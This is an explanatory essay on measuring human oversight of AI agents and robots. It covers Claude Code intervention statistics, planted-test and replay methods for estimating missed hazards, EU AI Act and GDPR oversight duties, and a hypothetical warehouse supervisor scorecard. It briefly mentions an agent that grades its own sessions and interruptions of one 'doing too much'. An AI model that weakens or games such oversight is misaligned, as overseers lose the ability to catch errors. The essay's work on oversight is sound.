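Anthropic's 2026 study of its coding agent, Claude Code, measured how often people intervened, but nothing in it suggests that the company judged anyone by the result. That removes one obvious motive for people to hold back from intervening. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell by 39%, which looked like real improvement because success on the hardest tasks doubled.

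The agent probably did improve, but these figures do not cover the same work. The success rate covers only the hardest category of task, while the published average for interventions includes other tasks. Staff may also have changed the mix of tasks they gave the agent. Claude itself judged which sessions succeeded, and the study does not report how many errors people missed.

Many of the interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. In a sample of 500,000 from the wider user base, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Supervision style may not be the only reason experienced users interrupt more often. Anthropic notes that they may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings steer newcomers towards approving each step.

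How supervisors compare can also depend on whether interventions are counted per instruction or per finished task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 sessions, found that Claude does more work per instruction for people who know more about the subject. An expert could therefore intervene more often than a novice per instruction but less often per finished task.

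Companies tend to choose the favourable explanation. When its California disengagement rate halved in 2018, Waymo wrote that a lower rate "shows that our cars are getting better". It also wrote that disengagements in new territory were "actually a good thing", because they help engineers find faults. Both statements can be true, but together they allow a company to present either a rise or a fall in the rate as good news.

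Replay and planted tests can settle more together than either can alone. The table compares the original team in the worked example with two others that have almost the same low count.

| | Original machine, no penalty | Original machine, penalty of 5 | Safer machine, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 1,143 | 304 | 306 |
| Needed, according to replay | 90 (8%) | 70 (23%) | 15 (5%) |
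| Planted tests caught, out of 50 | 45 | 35 | 36 |
| Estimated hazards | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Estimated misses | 10 | 30 | 5 |

Planted tests alone would not distinguish the penalised team from the team with the safer machine, because supervisors who know that hazards are rare reasonably demand more evidence before intervening, and so catch fewer tests. Dividing the number of needed interventions by the share of tests caught gives an estimate of how many hazards there were. The penalised team made 70 needed interventions and caught 70% of its tests, which gives an estimate of 100 hazards, 30 of them missed. With only fifty tests, the 95% range for the number missed is about 17 to 54.

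The estimate assumes that replay classifies interventions correctly, that planted tests are as hard as real hazards, and that the tests do not change how supervisors behave. If the tests are too easy, as they are at airports, the estimate will be too low. It is still more informative than comparing two versions of a count, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did in its scram pilot.

### What the law asks

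Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to give overseers training, authority and support.

Neither article mentions overseers' pay, targets or appraisals, so a company could install a stop button, train someone to use it and still reduce that person's bonus each time they press it. A regulator might argue that such a person lacks real authority, but nobody can test that argument until the duties apply. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk and to August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls oversight an organisational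 design problem before it is an interface one, whereas Article 14 is mostly about the system.

Data protection law applies to decisions about people, so it would cover many automated decisions on credit or jobs but not a robot's choice of route. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that seriously affect someone and are made by a machine alone. European regulators' guidelines say that this rule still applies if the human review is only a token one, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. The guidelines do not discuss how employers should reward reviewers.

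Guidance on AI from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, says that reviewers should be confident that they will not be penalised for overriding the system. It also advises organisations to analyse how often reviewers accept or reject the system's output, and why. This monitoring is sensible, but reviewers could end up being judged by their rejection rates, and a reviewer who is afraid of looking like a rubber stamp might start to overrule good decisions.

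### A scorecard for a robot team

Suppose five remote supervisors watch a fleet of warehouse robots and deal with 10,000 situations each quarter. In the second quarter, better software cuts hazards from 100 to 60. A new manager also starts asking supervisors to explain every stop, which they experience as a penalty of 5. Interventions fall from 1,143 to 179, and the manager wants to know why. The figures below are hypothetical, and the ranges reflect only the uncertainty from having fifty planted tests.

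| Measure | Who produces it | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robots** | | | |
| Needed interventions | Outside engineers, by replay | 90 | 37 |
| Estimated hazards | Calculated | 100 (94–114) | 60 (50–77) |
| **Supervisors, as a team** | | | |
| Planted faults caught, out of 50 | Testers from another site | 45 | 31 |
| Median delay before catching one | Same testers | 2.0 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
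| Estimated missed hazards | Calculated | 10 (4–24) | 23 (13–40) |
| Misses in 500 random quiet situations | Independent auditor | 1 | 1 |
| Misses among the 200 closest approaches to people | Same auditor | 4 | 9 |
| **For information, with no target** | | | |
| Unneeded interventions | Outside engineers, by replay | 1,053 | 142 |

The robots have improved by about 40%, but supervisors probably missed more hazards than before, although the ranges for misses overlap. The random audit doesn't help settle this, as expected with so few misses, but the audit of close approaches also suggests that misses increased.

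Rarer hazards cannot explain the whole change. If supervisors had adjusted sensibly to the safer robots, they would still have caught about 43 of the 50 planted faults and made about 730 unneeded interventions, but they caught 31 faults and made 142 unneeded interventions. The drop in unneeded interventions suggests that they now demand stronger evidence before intervening, not that they have become worse at recognising faults.

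The manager cannot use the scorecard to rank the five supervisors. Each faced only ten planted faults, and a person who catches 90% in the long run will catch seven or fewer of ten about 7% of the time. In a team of five such people, there is a 30% chance that at least one will score that low in any quarter. The manager can show people their own results for practice but, based on the airport evidence, would need at least a hundred tests per person to draw even tentative conclusions about them.

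A fault planted to test a supervisor must not distract anyone from a real one. The testers could insert the planted fault into the video feed while a second person watches the actual robot, though this makes each test more expensive.

The manager's next step is to have someone outside the team ask the supervisors, in confidence, what has changed, and then to stop questioning them about individual stops. If catches rise towards 43 in the third quarter while estimated hazards stay near 60, the manager's questions probably caused the earlier drop.
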